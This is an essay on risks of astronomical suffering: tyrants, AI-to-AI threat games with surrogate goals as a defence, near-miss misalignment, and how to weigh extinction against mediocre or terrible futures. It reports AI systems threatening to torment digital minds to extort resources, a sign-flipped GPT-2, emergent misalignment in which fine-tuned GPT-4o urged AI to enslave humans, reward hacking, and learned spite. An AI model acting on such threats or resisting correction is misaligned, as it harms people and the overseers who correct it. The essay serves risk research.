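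The risk also depends on whether the people who control a technology have to act together. Suppose each person who might run a powerful AI system has a 12.9% chance of being psychopathic. In a committee of ten, there is a 75% chance that at least one member is psychopathic, but only about a 0.06% chance that six or more are. So the committee is much safer than a single leader if using the system requires a majority vote, but much more dangerous if any member can use it alone. These figures assume that members are chosen independently, so they would not hold if, for example, a psychopathic chairman picked his colleagues.

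### Screening leaders and embryos

Most tests for dark traits are interviews or questionnaires, and an intelligent person can easily fake the answers. Althaus and Baumann think the most dangerous people are cruel and manipulative but not impulsive. Such people mostly stay out of prison and have little reason to see a therapist, so psychologists rarely diagnose them. Experienced politicians can also misjudge them. Churchill said that Chamberlain had been wrong to trust Hitler, but he did not think he himself was wrong about Stalin.

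Althaus and Baumann therefore want researchers to develop measures that are hard to manipulate, possibly including brain scans that detect pleasure at the sight of pain. Institutions could use these measures to screen candidates for high office, the people whose feedback trains powerful AI systems, and the first people to have their minds uploaded.

Even a good test would make many mistakes. Suppose it identifies 90% of psychopathic candidates and wrongly flags 5% of the others. If 4.5% of candidates are psychopathic, more than half of the people it flags will not be psychopathic. Rejecting everyone it flags might be acceptable when choosing someone to oversee a powerful AI system, because other good candidates are usually available. Barring a politician from an election on such evidence would be much harder to justify, and a government could use the test to brand its opponents as psychopaths.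 Althaus and Baumann also recommend less controversial measures that would help even without a reliable test, such as stable democratic institutions and voting systems that reward compromise.

Their most controversial proposal concerns genetics. *Elucidating the role of negative parenting in the genetic v. environmental influences* (Dotterer, Vazquez and colleagues, 2023) studied 1,842 adult Finnish twins and found that genes explained 28% to 36% of the variation in psychopathic traits. It cites an earlier range of 24% to 67%. These estimates don't identify which genetic variants influence the traits. *The Genetic Architecture of Self-Reported Psychopathy in Adults* (Tubbs, Mallard and colleagues, 2026) searched for such variants in the genomes of up to 10,558 people. Common variants together explained 12% to 14% of the variation in psychopathy scores, but the study could not reliably link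 any particular location in the genome to psychopathy.

Althaus and Baumann argue that if parents start selecting embryos for other traits, it seems important to select against malevolence as well, for example by rejecting embryos with polygenic scores for dark traits above the 99th percentile. They consider this most important for children selected for extraordinary intelligence, because they think the risks posed by a brilliant sadist would outweigh any plausible benefit. They say they do not advocate genetic enhancement itself.

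The effect on the general population would be small. Even if a score captured all of the 12% and every parent in the world rejected embryos scoring in the top 1%, this would prevent at most about 7% of births of people in the top 1% for psychopathy, assuming the trait follows a bell curve. The other 93% or more would have ordinary scores and owe their psychopathy to rarer variants, upbringing or chance.

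The dangers may be greater than this benefit. A state that wanted obedient children could call independence and rebelliousness "antisocial tendencies" and select against those too. Some dark traits may also be useful in moderation, since a population that trusted everyone would be easy to exploit. Althaus and Baumann think public campaigns for such selection would be premature. The case for selection seems weak at present, because the possible misuse is serious and no useful score exists.

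### Why a threat can pay

People with dark traits are more likely to use threats at work, but people who aren't cruel can also make threats. In a 2017 talk, the Foundational Research Institute warned that agents competing for the same resources may cause suffering even if all of them dislike it.

Imagine that two companies own powerful AI systems. One system demands resources from the other and threatens to create and torment a huge number of digital minds if it does not get them. The threatener gets no pleasure from torment but knows that the target cares about it. The payoffs might look like this:

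| What happens | Threatener's payoff | Target's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody makes a threat | 0 | 0 |
| The target gives in | +10 | −10 |
| The target refuses and the threatener backs down | 0 | 0 |
| The target refuses and the threatener carries out the threat | −2 | −100 |

Suppose the threatener always carries out its threat if the target refuses, and the target gives in with probability q. The threatener's expected payoff is

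10q − 2(1 − q)

This is positive whenever q is greater than 1/6. If the target gives in to half of all threats, the threatener gains 4 on average, so making the threat is rational. The target loses 55 on average, and the other half of the threats end in torment that neither side wanted.

Once the target has refused, however, the threatener loses 2 by carrying out the threat and nothing by backing down. A target that expects the threatener to back down will refuse. To be believed, the threatener needs to commit itself in advance, perhaps by running a program that it can't change later. People find this kind of commitment difficult, but an AI system might be able to prove its commitment by showing the target its code. In this example, the target does better by giving in whenever the chance of punishment is above 10%.

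The target can also commit in advance by making itself unable to give in. A threatener that knows this has nothing to gain from a threat. The worst outcome comes when each side commits before it learns what the other has done, because neither can then avoid the punishment. AI systems that decide very quickly could get into this position before their owners notice. An assessor should therefore be suspicious of any technology that makes commitments irreversible and favors whoever commits first.

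### Surrogate goals

Baumann proposed a way to make such threats less harmful in *Using Surrogate Goals to Deflect Threats* (2018). The threatened party adds a new goal, hoping that threateners will target that goal instead. For example, an AI system might come to care a great deal about preventing anyone from making a platinum sphere of one exact size.

Suppose the target now treats the creation of such a sphere as exactly as bad as the torment, and the threatener loses the same 2 by making one. The threatener does just as well as before by threatening to make the sphere. The target still gives in half the time and loses 10 when it does, but when it refuses, the threatener only makes a useless platinum sphere. The target's average loss falls from 55 to 5, judged by its original values.

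Oesterheld and Conitzer (2022) developed a more general version of this idea in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*. A safe Pareto improvement changes the instructions that people give their representatives, such as AI systems, in a way that is certain to leave everyone at least as well off as they would have been without the change. The parties don't have to predict how the bargaining will turn out, so they can agree on the change even if they disagree about who would win.

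Surrogate goals work only if the threatener believes that the target cares about the spheres. A person could hardly convince anyone of this, although an AI system whose workings others can inspect might. The new goal also has to matter to the target as much as the original one. If the target cares less about spheres than about torment, the threatener will go back to threatening torment. If it cares more, it will give in more often and make threats more profitable.

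A surrogate goal could also encourage threats. Someone who would never threaten torture, or who fears how other countries would react to it, might be willing to threaten to make a platinum sphere. In this example, threats would have to become more than 11 times as common before the target was worse off overall, but that large margin depends entirely on how terrible the original threat was. The new goal might also not last, since a system that reconsiders its values could decide that caring about platinum spheres is absurd. A surrogate goal is also useless against sadists and fanatics, who want the suffering itself.

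Practical work is at an early stage. In 2025, the Center on Long-Term Risk began drafting policies that would make advanced AI systems more likely to use safe Pareto improvements, and it planned to turn these policies into concrete requests to AI companies in 2026. It is also studying why AI systems might not use such improvements by default and when promoting them could backfire. The organisation is small and hoped to raise $400,000 to meet its 2026 budget.

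### Near misses

In a near miss, developers get most of an AI system's values right but one element badly wrong. Tomasik (2018), in *Astronomical Suffering from Slightly Misaligned Artificial Intelligence*, argued that this could be worse than a complete failure. A system whose only goal is to make paperclips might kill everyone, but a system whose goals involve people has a reason to keep them alive. If its goal were to keep as many people alive as possible, regardless of how they felt, it might fill planets with people who wanted to die.

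Work that brings AI closer to human values could therefore reduce the risk of extinction while increasing the risk of vast suffering, at least until developers get the last elements right. DiGiovanni similarly thinks that aligning AI with human intentions is not sufficient to prevent s-risks, because the humans may have bad intentions, and not necessary, because many misaligned systems would have no use for suffering.

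An accident at OpenAI shows how one small error can reverse a system's goal. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) describe it in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. They were training the language model GPT-2 to continue pieces of text in ways that people would rate highly. In simplified form, the model learned to maximise

r − βD

where r is the predicted human rating, D measures how far the model has moved from its original way of writing, and β sets the size of the penalty for this. A change to the code accidentally reversed the sign of the reward. This would normally have produced gibberish, but the same bug also reversed the sign of the penalty, and the resulting model sought low ratings while still writing fluent English. The people rating the text had instructions to give very low marks to sexually explicit passages. The model soon wrote nothing else, however innocent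 the opening. The researchers were asleep at the time and discovered the problem only when training had finished.

The accident shows that a system trained to recognise what people like can also learn what they dislike, and that a simple mistake can make it pursue the wrong one. It doesn't prove that a similar mistake would cause an s-risk. The model produced offensive text, which is far less harmful, and it could not resist correction. The researchers noticed the fault as soon as they looked. A reversed sign in a powerful system would be catastrophic only if the system could act on its new goal, and stop people from interfering, before anyone noticed. A subtler error might be more dangerous because it would be more likely to pass testing.

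Some safeguards are fairly simple. Ziegler and colleagues suggest letting anyone who rates the output stop the training. A surrogate goal, such as a very strong aversion to platinum spheres, might also help, because the system would probably make spheres if someone accidentally reversed its goals. The Foundational Research Institute gives the toy example of a superintelligent AI that shuts itself down after 1,000 years. Such a shutdown would do little to prevent extinction but would keep suffering from continuing indefinitely.

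Training can also make a model malicious when nobody has reversed anything. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o to write code with hidden security flaws. When they asked it selected questions unrelated to programming, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, and some recommended that AI enslave humans. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which contributed to this work, considers malicious personas of this kind an especially worrying failure for s-risks.

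One remedy is inoculation prompting, in which researchers ask for the bad behaviour during training and remove the request afterwards. The model then learns to behave badly when asked, instead of becoming malicious in general. According to the Center, Anthropic found that the method also works against the misalignment that arises when models learn to cheat their reward systems.

The Center has also investigated whether models can learn spite, meaning a willingness to harm others even when doing so harms themselves. It trained models on constant-sum games, in which one player's gain is always another player's loss, to see whether the models would become spiteful in other settings. It had not published the results by the end of 2025. This matters because a spiteful system might carry out a threat even when it would lose nothing by backing down.

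### The case that deliberate suffering is very unlikely

Sceptics can argue that vast, extreme suffering is such a specific outcome that it would almost never happen unless somebody aimed for it, and that hardly anyone would. The Foundational Research Institute accepts much of this. In its talk, it says it is very unlikely that anyone will create an AI whose ultimate goal is suffering, or that humans will intentionally create large numbers of suffering AI systems. DiGiovanni also says that the worst s-risks seem much less likely than human extinction.

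Each way of reaching such an outcome requires several unlikely events. A cruel ruler would have to gain lasting control of the world and still want victims after all his enemies were dead. Two powerful AI systems would have to fail to reach a bargain, although both would lose from a conflict and surrogate goals might be available. A near miss would have to go undetected in testing, lead to suffering, and occur in a system that nobody could correct.

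The Institute replies that evil intent accounts for only a tiny part of the danger. Suffering could also come from AI systems that can't tell anyone they are in pain, or from conflicts between agents who take no pleasure in suffering. This reply is a good defence of concern about s-risks in general, but it largely concedes the sceptics' point about cruelty.

The sceptics' argument is weaker, however, if a small share of future resources would be enough to cause suffering on a large scale. The Milky Way has at least 100 billion stars. A ruler who controlled it could devote one star system in a million to punishing his enemies, hardly notice the loss, and still have 100,000 systems full of victims.

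## Weighing the outcomes against each other

When a technology choice makes one bad outcome less likely and another more likely, an assessor needs a common scale to compare extinction, a mediocre future and a terrible one. The comparison can depend on how much suffering counts against happiness. For example, if a ruler tortured the people of 100,000 star systems but left the rest of the galaxy happy, whether that galaxy was better than an empty one would depend on this weighting.

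Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025) uses gambles to define a scale for comparing futures. Extinction scores 0, and the best feasible future, defined as the 99.99th percentile of how well things might go, scores 1. A future scores 0.1 if it is exactly as good as a gamble with a 10% chance of the best feasible future and a 90% chance of extinction. A near-best future scores at least 0.9. The scale does not work for moral views on which some outcomes cannot be compared or should not be weighted by their probability.

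### Existential impact and trajectory impact

In *Beyond Existential Risk*, Forethought splits the value of an action into two parts. An action can change the chance that humanity avoids an existential catastrophe, or it can change how good the future will be if humanity does avoid one. Write P for the chance of avoiding catastrophe and K for the expected value of the future in that case. The letter x marks the action, and b marks a baseline in which the time or money goes to waste. The gain from the action is then

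(Px − Pb) × Kb + Px × (Kx − Kb)

The first term is the action's existential impact and the second is its trajectory impact.

Forethought's main example is a world in which advanced bioweapons allow small terrorist groups to kill everyone. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to 0%. It would also reduce cultural and moral diversity and lock in more authoritarian control, which would make the future 5% less valuable at every later time. If the future without a world government is worth 1 provided humanity survives, the existential impact is 0.01 × 1, a gain of 0.01. The trajectory impact is 1 × (0.95 − 1), a loss of 0.05. Expected value falls from 0.99 to 0.95, so the world government is the worse choice in this example.

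Removing a risk of extinction completely is worth a permanent loss of value only if the risk is larger than the loss. If the full value of the future is 1, a world government that removed a 10% risk of extinction but permanently lost 5% of that value would raise expected value from 0.90 to 0.95. Real governments could estimate the risk roughly but could hardly estimate the loss at all, because nobody could measure a 5% loss in the value of the whole future. The example also assumes that the world government has no other benefits, such as preventing wars between great powers.

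When an action improves both survival and the quality of the future, the split between the two terms is partly a matter of convention. Suppose a project raises the chance of survival from 50% to 100% and the value of surviving from 0.5 to 1. The total gain is 0.75, of which the formula assigns 0.25 to existential impact and 0.5 to trajectory impact. Counting the gain in value before the gain in survival would reverse the split. The decision should rest on the total, which is the same either way.

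### Survival compared with a better future

In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) uses a similar calculation to argue that improving the futures in which humanity survives may be about as important as survival itself. By "surviving" he means avoiding a near-total loss of value this century, so permanent rule by worthless AI systems counts as not surviving. He supposes that humanity has an 80% chance of surviving and that, if it does, the future will be worth 10% of the best feasible one. He says both figures are close to his own views.

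The expected value of the future is then 0.8 × 0.1, or 8 points out of 100. Making survival certain would raise this to 10 points, a gain of 2. Keeping the chance of survival at 80% but making the surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 80, a gain of 72. A surviving future that only just counted as near-best would add 64. Raising the value of the surviving future from 10% to 12.5% of the best possible would do as much good as removing every risk to survival.

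MacAskill gives the combinations in the first three rows of this table, and the rest show how quickly the comparison changes.

| Chance of survival | Value if humanity survives | Points from certain survival | Points from the best feasible future | Second gain divided by first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 2 | 72 | 36 |
| 95% | 5% | 0.25 | 90.25 | 361 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.01 | 98.01 | 9,801 |
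| 80% | 50% | 10 | 40 | 4 |
| 80% | 80% | 16 | 16 | 1 |
| 50% | 80% | 40 | 10 | 0.25 |

These figures compare complete solutions, and nobody can completely solve either problem. On MacAskill's numbers, adding one percentage point to the value of survival is worth eight times as much as adding one percentage point to its probability. Work on survival is still the better use of money if a dollar spent on it adds more than eight times as many percentage points as a dollar spent on improving the future. This is quite possible, because people know some ways to make a pandemic less likely, whereas nobody has a tested way to make the far future one point better. MacAskill considers this the best argument against his position, so he claims only that the two kinds of work are roughly comparable.

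He also gives two arguments in the other direction. Most people already want to avoid catastrophe for selfish reasons, so work on the quality of the far future gets less attention. And a world that needs saving from extinction is probably badly coordinated, which makes its future worth less than average. If such worlds were worth 5% of the best feasible future instead of 10%, guaranteeing survival would add only 1 point.

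### Whether 10% is too low

Accepting the 10% figure means believing that the average future in which humanity survives is no better than a gamble with a 90% chance of extinction. Few people would believe this about a future they could picture. Forethought describes a "common-sense utopia" of 100 billion happy, free people, with lasting peace, restored nature and very little suffering. It concedes that it isn't intuitively obvious that such a world falls far short of the best.

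The argument for a low figure is that one serious mistake could waste most of the future's value without anyone noticing. Earlier societies kept slaves and subjugated women, and often even the victims did not see these arrangements as wrong. A future society might own digital minds as property when they should be free, or give them the vote and lose everything distinctively human. It might fill the universe with blissful machines when knowledge and friendship also matter, or pursue those when only bliss matters. Even an ideal society might stay too small. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so if value grows in proportion to the resources people use well, an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of what was possible.

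Forethought illustrates this with a toy model in which the value of the future is the product of several independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average factor is 0.5, but the average future is worth about 0.03. A future that scored 0.63 on all five factors would be worth about 0.1.

This result depends almost entirely on the assumptions. A civilisation wise enough to get one factor right would probably do better on the others too. If each civilisation had the same score on all five factors, the average would rise from 0.03 to 0.17. If strengths could make up for weaknesses, so that one should average the factors instead of multiplying them, it would be 0.5. The model shows how a figure like 10% could be right, but it is not evidence that it is.

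The 10% also depends on whether people will aim at such a narrow target. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* argues that the prospects are poor whether or not moral truths exist. If they exist, they may seem so alien that people who learn them don't want to act on them. People might also avoid moral knowledge if they expect it to change their behaviour. If there are no moral truths, two people who came to believe that only pleasure matters would still have to agree on which of countless possible experiences were the most pleasant.

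An optimist can reply that altruists will gradually own more of the world, because they care about future people and so save more than others do. But a patient person might be saving for something worthless, and the most important decisions may come before the savings have grown. Trade between people with different values could preserve some of the value that would otherwise be lost to disagreement.

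The argument about alien truths is a good reason not to be confident of a near-best future, but it seems to be weaker support for any particular number. If there are no moral truths, "the best feasible future" means something different to each person. Someone who mainly wants health, freedom and an end to suffering might reasonably value the average surviving future at 50% or 80% of the best feasible one. Survival work would then account for a much larger share of the potential gains in the table.

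### Bostrom's rule and the claim that futures fall into two groups

Bostrom's rule of thumb for people who want to do good impartially, maxipok, is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. Under this rule, the governments threatened by bioterrorists should form the world government.

The rule would be a good one if nearly all likely futures were either very good or nearly worthless, a claim that Forethought calls Dichotomy. Small improvements within either group would then matter little compared with moving from a nearly worthless future to a very good one. Bostrom recognised that his rule depends on something like this, and wrote that existential risk is a less useful concept if many scenarios are about equally plausible and vary continuously in how good they are.

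Bostrom expects two groups because he thinks many sufficiently good civilisations would gradually approach the best path. Forethought compares this to a planet's gravity, which captures any object that comes close enough and lets the others escape. One version of the idea is that a person can enjoy only so much luxury, so someone who owned a galaxy would have only moral aims left to spend it on. But some selfish desires have no natural limit. If many people each want to be the richest, no amount of wealth will satisfy them all. People with moral aims may also have the wrong ones, and use their wealth to build endless temples, for example. And a permanent dictator could choose a future of almost any value.

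Another defence of Dichotomy is that value has an upper limit, which most surviving civilisations would come close to. In its favour, most people would keep the common-sense utopia rather than accept a 99.9% chance of extinction for a 0.1% chance of something better, however good it was. But the limit would have to be low enough for ordinary successful futures to approach it and high enough that the present world does not. It would also apply only to good things. Making a hell ten times larger seems to make it about ten times worse, so terrible futures would still differ enormously in how bad they are.

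Dichotomy might also hold because the best use of resources is so much better than any other that the rest are worth almost nothing by comparison. In one survey, more than half the respondents said that their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense, which suggests that the best possible experiences might be far beyond ordinary ones. But perceived brightness and loudness grow much more slowly than the physical stimulus, and pleasure may do the same. Forethought also asks readers to choose between ten years as good as the best moments of their lives and three days of the best possible experience followed by almost ten neutral years. Few would confidently take the three days, which would be the better choice if the best possible experience were more than about 1,200 times as good. Forethought remains undecided on this question.

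Its better objection, which applies even if the best use of resources is that extreme, is that different parties may divide the universe between them. If those who use resources in the best way control 30% of the galaxies and everyone else produces almost nothing of value, the future is worth about 0.3, which is in neither group of outcomes. Small changes in the shares then matter a great deal. On MacAskill's figures, raising the best users' share from 10% to 12.5% would be worth as much as eliminating the risk of extinction.

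Uncertainty also counts against Dichotomy. Someone who gives equal weight to a theory that puts the common-sense utopia at 0.8 and one that puts it near 0 should value it at about 0.4, assuming the two theories agree on how much is at stake. A defender of Dichotomy could reply that a theory on which the best futures are a thousand times better than ordinary ones has higher stakes, so it should dominate. But by the same reasoning, a theory on which they are ten billion times better should dominate that one, and so on without end.

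Some defenders of maxipok argue instead that only extinction has permanent effects. Forethought replies that this would support a different rule, maximising the chance that some civilisation originating on Earth survives. Preventing an AI takeover would then no longer be a priority, because the AI systems would carry on a civilisation even if they killed everyone.

Maxipok still seems a reasonable guide when an action, such as developing better vaccines, makes catastrophe less likely and has few other lasting effects. It fails when safety comes from a permanent change in who holds power, which is also when people frightened of extinction are most likely to rely on it.

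### Adding a terrible future

The comparisons so far include no outcome worse than extinction. The formula for existential and trajectory impact gives every existential catastrophe a value of 0, so replacing a permanent hell with painless extinction would score 0 on both terms. But some futures may well be worse than extinction. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* describes one way this could happen, in which powerful groups threaten one another and carry out some of the threats.

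Suppose there is a 10% chance of extinction (worth 0), a 60% chance of a mediocre future (0.1), a 29% chance of a near-best future (counted as 1) and a 1% chance of a terrible future, worth −k. The expected value is

0.6 × 0.1 + 0.29 × 1 − 0.01 × k = 0.35 − 0.01k

If the terrible future is as bad as the near-best one is good, k is 1 and the expected value is 0.34. The expected value is zero when k is 35 and negative when k is larger. This threshold depends on the 1% probability of a terrible future. It would be about 350 if the probability were only 0.1%, and about 7 if it were 5%.

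An assessor can use the same figures to compare ways of improving the future. The table below shows the gain in points from removing a tenth of each bad outcome, assuming that futures saved from extinction have the same odds of the other outcomes as any other surviving future, that improved mediocre futures become near-best, and that improved terrible futures become mediocre.

| k | Expected value | Extinction cut from 10% to 9% | Mediocre futures cut from 60% to 54% | Terrible futures cut from 1% to 0.9% |
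|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34 | +0.4 | +5.4 | +0.1 |
| 10 | 25 | +0.3 | +5.4 | +1.0 |
| 35 | 0 | 0 | +5.4 | +3.5 |
| 100 | −65 | −0.7 | +5.4 | +10.0 |

Preventing terrible futures becomes the best of the three once k exceeds about 54. Preventing extinction comes last when k is 10, and when k is 100 it does harm on average. But that would not be a reason to seek extinction. Even then, preventing a tenth of the terrible futures does about 14 times as much good as raising the probability of extinction by one percentage point. It also doesn't require killing anyone, and people with almost any values could support it.

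The right value of k depends on both moral and factual questions. MacAskill estimates that, given moral uncertainty, bad things such as suffering deserve about four to ten times as much weight as good things such as happiness. If a terrible future produced suffering as efficiently as a near-best one produced happiness, k would be between 4 and 10 and the expected value between 0.31 and 0.25. MacAskill suspects that work on good futures is generally a higher priority than work on s-risks, though he is far from certain. He thinks people will create terrible things less often than they miss chances to create good ones, and notes that some people who work on s-risks doubt that they know how to reduce those risks.

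### How moral views change the answer

Population ethics is the branch of philosophy that compares outcomes with different numbers of people. Under the total view, the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of well-being, so the absence of a possible happy person is a loss even though nobody is deprived. The size of the future therefore matters enormously. In *"Disappointing Futures" Might Be As Important As Existential Risks*, Michael Dickens imagines equal chances of extinction, of a civilisation that never leaves Earth, and of one that settles the galaxy and is a trillion times as valuable as the Earth-bound one. He concludes that preventing the Earth-bound outcome would be a trillion times better than preventing extinction.

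That ratio comes from assuming that people who escape extinction always stay on Earth. If they had an even chance of settling the galaxy, preventing the Earth-bound outcome would be only about twice as good as preventing extinction. The example still shows why someone who holds the total view might see staying comfortably on Earth forever as almost as bad as extinction.

The total view also implies that enough happy lives can make up for any number of miserable ones, even if the happy lives are barely worth living. Philosophers call a version of this the Very Repugnant Conclusion. According to *Critique of MacAskill's "Is It Good to Make Happy People?"*, MacAskill considers it the strongest objection to the view he favours.

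Person-affecting views lead to quite different priorities. On these views, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone who exists or will exist anyway. Extinction is still terrible, because it would kill everyone alive. A 10% chance of it within the next few years means about 820 million expected deaths. But the happy people who would never be born do not add to the loss. A mediocre far future is hardly a loss, because different choices now would lead to different people being born, so the people living in that future would not have existed in a better one. The 5.4 points in the table would almost disappear, except for improvements enjoyed by people who exist or will exist anyway.

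On a strict reading of person-affecting views, a far future full of suffering is not worse for anyone either, because its victims would otherwise never have existed. Most people find that absurd. Many defenders of these views therefore add an asymmetry, under which creating a miserable life is bad but creating a happy one is not good. Terrible futures then matter a great deal, and happy people elsewhere cannot make up for them. Dickens makes a similar point that if settlers took wild animals to other planets, the animals' suffering might matter more under such views than under the total view.

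Suffering-focused views also give priority to the terrible future, but they vary in strength. The weakest use a larger k. Under stronger ones, no amount of happiness can outweigh extreme suffering, so any chance of a terrible future counts for more than every possible gain. On the strictest view, only suffering matters, so the near-best future has no positive value, and painless extinction would be better than any future with even one bad day in it. Many people reject the strictest view for this reason, but the weaker ones don't imply this. Someone who gives extreme suffering fifty times the weight of extreme happiness can still want humanity to survive if terrible futures are unlikely enough.

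If there is a limit on how good the future can be, preventing mediocre futures matters less. Suppose k is 10 and the mediocre future in the example scores 0.8 instead of 0.1 because it is already close to the limit. Removing a tenth of the mediocre futures then adds 1.2 points instead of 5.4. Removing a tenth of the terrible ones adds 1.1, and removing a tenth of the extinction risk adds 0.7. These gains are close enough that the choice between them depends mainly on which is easiest to achieve.

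However, Forethought finds that few limited views are so forgiving. If the limit applies to the whole universe, which may contain vast numbers of alien civilisations, then humanity can change the total only slightly, and small changes count almost in full. If it applies only to humanity's contribution, it matters whether one adds up the good and the bad separately. The galaxy with 100,000 star systems full of victims shows the difference:

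- Without any limits, one bad system in a million cancels out the rest only if suffering there weighs about a million times as much as happiness elsewhere.
- With separate limits on good and bad, and a common-sense utopia around one star already more than halfway to the limit on good, both the happiness and the suffering come close to their limits. The galaxy is then worth about as much as extinction.
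- With a limit on good but none on bad, the galaxy is far worse than extinction.

Applying the limit after subtracting the bad from the good avoids this result, because the happy systems vastly outnumber the others. But if a universe had almost exactly equal amounts of good and bad, adding one happy solar system could then turn a future worth nothing into a near-best one.

Nobody knows which of these views is right, and averaging them is harder than it sounds. Forethought compares a cautious option with an ambitious one. The cautious option gives a 90% chance of common-sense utopia, a 5% chance of the best feasible future and a 5% chance of extinction. The ambitious one gives a 70% chance of the best feasible future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of a dystopia. Using Forethought's illustrative values, and treating the dystopia as the worst feasible future, three views give these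 results:

| View | Value of common-sense utopia | Value of worst feasible future | Cautious option | Ambitious option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | 0.0001 | −1 | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| Limits on good and bad | 0.8 | −1 | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| Limit on good only | 0.8 | −10,000 | 0.77 | −999 |

A simple average strongly favours the cautious option, because the −999 outweighs all the other figures. But that average assumes that the best feasible future is better than extinction by the same amount on all three views. If we instead assume that the worst future is equally bad on the first and third views, every figure for the first view becomes 10,000 times as large, and the ambitious option wins by about 1,667 to 167. Only the exchange rate between the moral theories differs between the two calculations. An assessor who averages moral views should therefore try more than one exchange rate before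 trusting the result.

### What the probability estimates are worth

All these calculations need probabilities. Most published estimates concern extinction or existential catastrophe in general, and very few separate a mediocre future from a terrible one. Aird (2020) collected dozens of estimates in a public database, introduced in the post *Database of existential risk estimates*. One contributor to the post's discussion reported having seen few estimates of what share of the future's possible value people will achieve.

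Dickens looked for forecasts of disappointing futures and found so few that he ran his own poll in a Facebook group for effective altruists, people who try to use evidence to do as much good as they can. Twelve people answered. He also answered a list of questions about the future and compared his answers with those of Tomasik and Pablo Stafforini, who has a strong record in forecasting competitions.

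| Source | What they estimated | Estimate | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | Chance that humanity avoids every existential catastrophe and achieves something close to the best future | About 50% | Personal judgment |
| Dickens's poll | Chance that civilisation lasts and avoids dystopia but never achieves its potential | Median 40%, mean 39% | 12 volunteers |
| Tomasik | Chance that human-inspired space settlement, if it happens, causes net suffering | 72% | Personal judgment |
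| Dickens | The same | 40% | Personal judgment |
| Stafforini | The same | 1% | Personal judgment |
| Paul Christiano, an AI researcher | Share of the future's expected value lost through failure to align AI | About 10% | A number he said he made up |
| David Denkenberger, a risk researcher | Share of the far future's potential lost each year to the risk of full-scale nuclear war | About 0.29% | A model and a survey with 7 replies |

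Dickens puts the chance that civilisation achieves its potential at about 1 in 50. He sees a 1 in 3 chance that civilisation lasts a long time but is negative overall or only weakly positive, and a 1 in 6 chance that it lasts a long time and is fairly good but far below what it could be.

Only the estimates of net suffering come close to measuring s-risks, and they leave out futures in which galaxies are mostly happy but also contain vast suffering. The estimates depend on moral judgments as well as predictions. Tomasik and Stafforini might expect exactly the same future and still disagree about whether its suffering outweighs its happiness. An assessor who uses Tomasik's 72% as a probability and then gives suffering extra weight may be counting the same moral judgment twice.

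The poll is weak evidence even about the opinions of effective altruists. On every question, at least one person answered 0.1% or less and at least one answered 90% or more. The mean of 39% is based on 12 widely varying answers, so its margin of error is roughly 20 percentage points either way, even before allowing for self-selection. Some respondents evidently understood "potential" differently from others.

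Denkenberger's figure depends partly on a small survey, though it looks more scientific because it comes from a model. The model multiplies the yearly probability of nuclear war by the share of long-run potential that such a war would destroy. To estimate that share, he wrote to 31 researchers and received seven replies, one of them his own. When Sandberg adapted the model, the result fell from 0.29% to 0.051%.

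Combining many estimates would help if their errors were independent, but Aird warns that many of the people in his database had probably seen one another's figures or discussed the subject with each other. Their estimates also cover different questions and time periods. Estimates of the chance of a catastrophe caused by AI range from 0.05% to 50%, although the lower figure covers only one way it could happen. The database dates from May 2020, before most of the progress in AI that now shapes people's expectations.

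No track record can show whose estimates are right, and bias could push them in either direction. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* cites research on optimism bias, which makes people overestimate the likelihood of good events and underestimate that of bad ones. People also tend to avoid thinking about horrors. But most people who publish estimates of s-risks already worry about them, so their figures may be too high.

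*An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* points to better methods, such as fault trees, which break a disaster down into the separate failures that would have to occur, and the structured ways of questioning experts that conservation biologists have developed. These methods work best when researchers can define the outcome precisely, so they should be more useful for a particular route to a terrible future, such as the mass production of digital minds that can suffer, than for a question as vague as whether humanity will achieve its potential.

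Current disagreements are large enough to reverse priorities. Ord gives a 50% chance to something close to the best future, so the future's expected value is at least 45 points if "close" means near-best. On MacAskill's figures, it is about 8. Dickens infers that Ord either considers disappointing futures very unlikely or counts them as existential catastrophes. In the first case, nearly all the missing value comes from catastrophes, and preventing every one of them would add 45 to 50 points. On MacAskill's figures, making survival certain this century would add 2.

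## Deciding whether these outcomes deserve priority

The estimates from Ord and MacAskill point to different priorities, but using them this way assumes that people should multiply probabilities by values that extend millions of years ahead. Many critics reject that method, and others accept it but get much smaller expected values. The dispute matters because money spent on laboratory safety cannot also buy malaria nets, and a country that delays a medical technology out of caution lets some patients die. Strong priority would let p-risks and s-risks outweigh nearly every other claim, while moderate priority would make them one serious claim among several.

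### Tiny chances of vast outcomes

Expected value calculations count every probability, however small. If 10^16 lives lie ahead, a one in 10^15 chance of saving them is worth ten lives, so someone who maximizes expected value should prefer it to rescuing nine people from a burning building. Cremer and Kemp cite Bostrom's much higher estimate of 10^58 happy simulated lives, which would make even a one in 10^50 chance worth 100 million lives.

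Wilkinson (2022), in *In defense of fanaticism*, illustrates the problem with a choice he calls Dyson's Wager. A donor has $2,000. One charity will certainly use it to prevent a death from malaria. The other charity researches how to compute with positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future, and there is a minuscule chance that the donation will lead to infinitely many blissful lives. Fanaticism is the view that for any certain good, and any probability above zero, some finite prize is large enough that gambling on it is better than taking the certain good. Wilkinson accepts this view and knows it sounds absurd, but he distrusts intuitions about small probabilities. In one study, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence that was wrong one time in 100 as on evidence that was wrong one time in a million.

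*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) describes a dying person to whom God gives a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket with a 99.9% chance of giving ten years, then for one with a 99.8% chance of giving 100 years, and so on. Each swap makes the prize ten times larger and the chance only a thousandth smaller, so each seems worth making. After 50,000 swaps, the person holds a ticket for 10^50,000 years that has less than one chance in 10^21 of working, and dies that night.

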